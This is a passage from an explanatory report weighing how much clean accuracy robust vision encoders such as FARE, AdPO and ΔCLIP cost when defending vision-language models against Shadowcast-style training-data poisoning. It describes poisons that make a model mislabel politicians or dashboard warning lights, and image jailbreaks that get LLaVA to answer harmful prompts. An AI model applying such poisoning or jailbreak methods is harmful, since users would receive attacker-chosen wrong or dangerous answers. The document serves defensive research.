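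Keeping the ordinary encoder alongside a robust one would probably remove much of this protection. Some vision-language models combine several encoders, and Malik and colleagues tried AdvXL-G together with CLIP. At 8/255, the combination's captioning score was 10.9, compared with 75.6 for AdvXL-G alone. The attack could work through CLIP's features, and the robust features did not correct the error. A poison might likewise give the CLIP half of the input Trump's features while the robust half still represents Biden. The language model could then learn the wrong name from the CLIP half. At inference, though, a clean photograph of Trump would have Trump's features in both halves, so the robust half might still lead the model to the right name.

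## What a robust encoder costs in accuracy

Robust encoders represent unaltered images less accurately than the ordinary encoders they replace. With FARE, the loss is negligible for typical photographs of common objects but much larger for tasks that depend on fine detail, which probably include recognizing the faces and warning lights that Shadowcast used. Encoders from 2025 and 2026 have recovered much of this loss, but the best of them either needed web-scale training or were trained against perturbations of only 2/255. Any remaining loss affects every query, even if no one ever poisons the training data.

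### Why stability costs detail

Suppose that no perturbation within the budget ε moves an encoder's features by more than $M$, and take two pictures, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose pixel values differ by at most 2ε. The picture halfway between them is within ε of both, so

$$\|F(x_1) - F(x_2)\| \le 2M .$$

Adversarial training makes $M$ small, so the encoder has to give the two pictures similar features even if they show different things. At ε = 4/255, this applies to pictures that differ by up to eight brightness steps.

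Photographs of different things nearly always differ by more than that, so the inequality alone doesn't explain the loss. Accuracy falls because adversarial training teaches the encoder to ignore faint patterns, including useful ones. In a satellite image, a slight texture may be all that separates crops from pasture, and ordinary CLIP is usually right to use it when the image is unaltered.

But some details have too much contrast for a small perturbation to reproduce. Black letters on a white sign differ from their background by about 200 brightness levels, yet FARE makes LLaVA much worse at reading text. Part of the accuracy loss must therefore come from how developers train these encoders.

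### FARE's losses by task

Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE at two budgets so that developers could choose between accuracy and robustness. The table shows results on unaltered images. The classification rows give the percentage of images the encoder alone labels correctly, and the other rows give results from LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder swapped in.

| Task | CLIP | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
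|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, average of 13 collections | 73.1 | 67.0 | 61.1 |
| Everyday objects | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 93.2 | 91.1 | 87.1 |
| Car models | 77.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
| Kinds of flowers | 79.2 | 70.6 | 58.1 |
| Aircraft models | 31.8 | 26.7 | 22.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | 62.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 |
| LLaVA, average of four tasks | 76.2 | 71.1 | 65.0 |
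| Captions (COCO) | 115.5 | 109.9 | 102.4 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 74.5 | 71.7 | 68.3 |
| Questions about text in pictures (TextVQA) | 37.1 | 31.9 | 27.6 |
| Whether an object is present (POPE) | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 |

The losses vary widely across types of image, which the averages don't show. At 2/255, satellite images alone account for about half of the drop in average classification accuracy. At 4/255, FARE loses 18 percent of CLIP's accuracy on car models and 27 percent on flowers, but nothing on everyday objects.

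That last result holds only for easy photographs. Wang and colleagues, who built ΔCLIP, also tested FARE on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places. Accuracy fell from 68.9 percent with CLIP to 43.9 percent with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because they fool ordinary classifiers, it fell from 70.8 to 23.7 percent. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also found that robust CLIP did worse than standard CLIP on difficult natural images. "Robust" here therefore means resistant only to small, deliberate pixel changes. A developer whose users send badly framed phone pictures will probably see a larger loss than the averages suggest.

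POPE uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a knife, to measure how often a model hallucinates objects that aren't there. The score combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of objects present that the model finds. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 67, because half the questions have that answer. FARE at 4/255 thus loses nearly half of CLIP's advantage over that model.

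LLaVA lost only about two points on science questions, perhaps because the accompanying text contains much of the information. A larger language model did not make up for the weaker encoder. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's TextVQA score still dropped from 39.1 to 29.0 at 4/255.

LLaVA lost no accuracy with FARE on one test, VizWiz, a set of pictures and questions from blind people. In the ΔCLIP paper's measurements, it scored 55.4 with FARE and 54.1 with CLIP. The pictures are often blurred, so an encoder that relies less on fine detail may have less to lose. Many of the questions also can't be answered from the picture, and a model that recognizes less could score well by calling them unanswerable.

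FARE may struggle with text for several reasons. It is fine-tuned on ImageNet, whose classes are mostly animals and objects. Its loss also constrains the patch tokens only indirectly, and reading small letters probably depends on those tokens. Short fine-tuning on ImageNet can specialize an encoder. For example, TeCoA at 2/255 raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9 to 80.2 percent but lowered its average on the other datasets from 73.1 to 60.0 percent.

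### Faces and dashboard lights

None of these tests includes politicians or warning lights, so the accuracy loss for Shadowcast's concepts has to be estimated from similar tasks. Text reading is the best available guide for warning lights, which are small symbols with fixed shapes, much like letters. FARE's loss on text reading was 14 percent at 2/255 and 26 percent at 4/255. Telling two politicians apart is more like telling car models apart. The results on cat and dog breeds suggest a smaller loss, but they may be a poorer guide because ImageNet contains many dog breeds and no categories for individual politicians.

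The defense could therefore cause some of the errors it is meant to prevent. With a robust encoder, a model might sometimes confuse the low fuel light with the check engine light even without poisoning. These mistakes would be less frequent than under a successful attack, and no attacker would have chosen them, but they would occur in every deployment.

Visual instruction tuning might recover some of the lost accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues left LLaVA's connector and language model unchanged when they measured FARE's losses. A developer defending against poisons would install FARE before tuning, so the rest of the model could adapt to the new features. With enough correctly labeled pictures of each light, it might learn to use whatever differences remain. But tuning can't restore a difference that the encoder has removed, and how much accuracy it would recover, if any, is unknown.

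### What newer encoders recover

Four newer encoders can be compared with both ordinary CLIP and FARE on the same tasks. Each group of three scores in the table gives LLaVA's results on unaltered images with CLIP, FARE and the newer encoder, in that order. The caption scores are averages over COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of captioned photographs. CLIP's scores vary between rows because the research groups used different image sizes and settings, so only scores in the same row can be compared fairly.

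| Newer encoder | Its training budget | Captions: CLIP, FARE, newer | TextVQA: CLIP, FARE, newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdPO | 2/255 | 96.5, 90.5, 95.6 | 37.1, 31.9, 35.5 |
| DAFT | 4/255 | 102.4, 82.7, 80.8 | 45.3, 26.4, 25.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web-scale training | 100.3, 87.6, 96.1 | 42.9, 31.0, 39.0 |
| ΔCLIP | 4/255, then 8/255 | 100.3, 84.7, 100.1 | 46.1, 27.1, 45.1 |

The comparison of DAFT with FARE is the most closely matched, since Wang and colleagues (a different team from ΔCLIP's) trained both on the same COCO images with the same encoder design and budget. DAFT was slightly more robust than FARE but slightly less accurate, averaging 57.4 percent classification accuracy, compared with 58.3 for FARE and 76.4 for ordinary CLIP. Wang's team suggests that training with captions pushes the perturbed images further from the clean ones.

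For AdPO, Liu and colleagues also used FARE's encoder design, training images and budget, but they trained on the model's answers instead of its features. AdPO recovered about 85 percent of what FARE lost on captions and about 70 percent of what it lost on text reading. Its POPE score was 83.7, less than a point below CLIP's. In an ablation that appears to use VQAv2, AdPO scored 73.6 percent on clean images, compared with 66.3 percent for direct adversarial training, and was also more robust. At this budget, much of the accuracy loss evidently comes from the training method.

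But the budget was only 2/255, a quarter of what Shadowcast's poisons use. Liu and colleagues found that AdPO is weakest when the attacker's text is close to what the picture shows. Their attacks turned a crowd "walking" down a street into one "playing" there, and a white frisbee into a white plate. By preserving fine distinctions, AdPO may also leave them open to attack. A poisoner who chooses similar concepts would benefit from this weakness.

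At larger budgets, the best evidence comes from Malik and colleagues, who compared AdvXLCLIP-L with a FARE encoder of the same size and resolution, trained at 4/255. AdvXLCLIP-L recovered about two-thirds of what FARE lost on captions and text reading, and a little over half on question answering in general. It was also far more robust than FARE, so a developer doesn't have to give up robustness to regain accuracy. But AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on web-scale data. Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA around it, whereas they describe FARE as a plug-and-play baseline, so some of the gain may come from the language model adapting to the encoder.

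A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, almost closed the gap, scoring 100.0 on captions and 42.3 on text reading. Robustness may still reduce accuracy, because an ordinary encoder of the same size might have scored higher.

The same caution applies to ΔCLIP. It is larger than LLaVA's encoder and was trained on different data with richer captions. Its caption score in the table also benefits from larger input images than those used with the CLIP encoder beside it. When the ΔCLIP team compared it with an ordinary encoder at the same image size, LLaVA with ΔCLIP scored slightly lower on all seven tests, by a point or two on most.

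Comparing ΔCLIP with OpenCLIP, an ordinary encoder trained on different data from OpenAI's CLIP, helps separate the effect of training data from that of robustness. On car models, ΔCLIP reached 91.7 percent, OpenCLIP 89.6 and OpenAI's CLIP 79.4, so ΔCLIP's lead over OpenAI's encoder probably comes from its data. On satellite images, both ordinary encoders scored about 62 percent and ΔCLIP only 37.8. Robustness therefore seems to have caused this loss, which even web-scale training did not remove.

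Adversarial instruction tuning lowers accuracy further. Malik and colleagues found that it reduced AdvXLCLIP-L's caption score from 96.1 to 92.1 and its question-answering accuracy from 51.9 to 49.4 percent. In the ΔCLIP study, tuning at 4/255 lowered the average over four tasks from 79.4 to 77.9, but tuning at 8/255, which matches Shadowcast's perturbation budget, lowered it to 70.6. Image classifiers also lost much more accuracy when the perturbation budget used in training doubled.

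### Retraining and the supply of robust encoders

FARE, AdPO and DAFT don't require the developer to do any retraining, and they keep the original encoder's design, so they don't slow down the finished model. Someone has to fine-tune the encoder once, but this costs a tiny fraction of what training CLIP does.

The encoders that lose the least accuracy for their robustness require more training to adopt. A developer can download AdvXLCLIP-L but has to train LLaVA's connector and language model around it. This adds little work for a developer who was going to train the model from the start anyway, but one who wanted to tune a finished model on a few thousand new pictures, as in the Shadowcast experiments, has to repeat all the earlier training first. Most developers lack the computing resources to build an encoder like ΔCLIP. The ΔCLIP team estimates that adversarial training often adds five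 to ten times the computation of ordinary training.

Adversarial instruction tuning also takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary tuning when it uses three attack steps, as Malik and colleagues did. They found no benefit in using five steps.

Most of these encoders replace the one in LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. Newer models use their own encoders, which a developer can't simply replace with a robust CLIP. Liu and colleagues showed that the fine-tuning methods can also be applied to these encoders by making robust versions of those in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, two open models from 2025. FARE lowered Qwen2.5-VL's text-reading score from 79.3 to 65.1, while AdPO lowered it only to 79.2. For InternVL3.5, FARE lowered the score from 78.2 to 62.4, while AdPO raised it to 79.0.

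*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) describes R-Adapt, which leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. For Qwen3-VL, it uses about 2,000 perturbed images to fit a small addition to the encoder, starting from the attention pattern that a plain white image produces in the first layer. The defended model kept all its clean performance except on question answering with a training budget of 16/255, where it fell slightly to 98.3 percent. Under attack, it scored 76.7 percent on captions and 73.8 percent on questions.

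These figures suggest that robustness sacrifices almost no accuracy, but the attack may have been mild. The undefended Qwen3-VL still scored 28.7 and 37.9 percent under it, whereas strong attacks reduce the scores of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP to nearly zero. R-Adapt is a promising option for current models if it also withstands attacks designed specifically to defeat it.

Someone who tunes a closed model through its maker's interface has none of these options, because only the maker can change the encoder.

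### When the price is worth paying

Whether the defense pays depends on how much worse the attacker's errors are than ordinary ones. Let $c$ be the share of all queries that the robust encoder newly gets wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that the training data contain a working poison, $q$ the share of queries about the poisoned concept, $s$ the attack success rate and $r$ the share of attacks that the encoder stops. If one of the attacker's errors does $h$ times as much harm as an ordinary error, the encoder is worth its price when

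$$h > \frac{c}{p\,q\,s\,r} .$$

On VQAv2, FARE at 2/255 lowers accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, which would mean about 28,000 more wrong answers a day for a service that answers a million questions a day. Suppose that one question in a hundred concerns the poisoned concept and that the attack succeeds 95 percent of the time. A poison would then cause 9,500 wrong answers a day. If there is a one-in-ten chance of such a poison and the encoder would certainly stop it, the encoder prevents 950 wrong answers a day on average. It would therefore do more good than harm only if the attacker's errors were more than about 30 times as harmful as ordinary ones. With AdPO, which lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, that threshold drops to between 9 and 10 times.

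The probabilities are invented, but they show why a general-purpose assistant would rarely adopt FARE for the sake of poisons alone. The choice could be different for a narrower service, such as an app that explains dashboard lights. A large share of its queries may concern the concept under attack, and a driver who mistakes an engine fault for low fuel may ruin the engine. If strangers contribute the training pictures, $p$ is higher too. But an encoder that is poor at small symbols would also hurt this app more than most, so its developer would have to measure $c$ on pictures of warning lights instead of taking it from VQAv2.

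The accuracy loss also depends on which attacker the developer is defending against. Against poisons made with ordinary CLIP, an encoder trained at 2/255 may be enough, and AdPO suggests that such an encoder can reduce accuracy by about one point. Defending against poisons designed for the robust encoder requires something like AdvXLCLIP-L and the retraining it involves. FARE at 4/255 is hard to justify in either case, since it lowers LLaVA's four-task average by 11 points and may still fail against poisons designed for it. For reading documents or interpreting satellite images, the accuracy loss probably rules out FARE regardless of the attacker. Filtering the training data also has drawbacks, but it doesn't reduce the encoder's ability to capture fine detail.

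Protection from inference-time attacks can justify the lost accuracy even if no poison ever arrives. One such attack is the jailbreak, in which an altered picture gets the model to answer harmful requests. Schlarmann and colleagues tried 40 harmful prompts on LLaVA. With unaltered pictures, 12 succeeded with CLIP and 13 with FARE. With pictures altered at 16/255, 24 succeeded with CLIP but only 15 with FARE. They warn that better attacks might do more damage. Malik and colleagues also found that their robust models produced much less toxic text under such attacks. A developer who needs this protection anyway gets any resistance to poisons without losing more accuracy.

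Malik and colleagues achieved some of this robustness without a robust encoder by adding random noise to each image before giving it to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. Scores under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. The defense worked even when attackers accounted for the noise, but not when they had full knowledge of the defense. Noise at inference does nothing about a poison that the model has already learned, so a developer who chooses it over a robust encoder still has to protect the training data in some other way.
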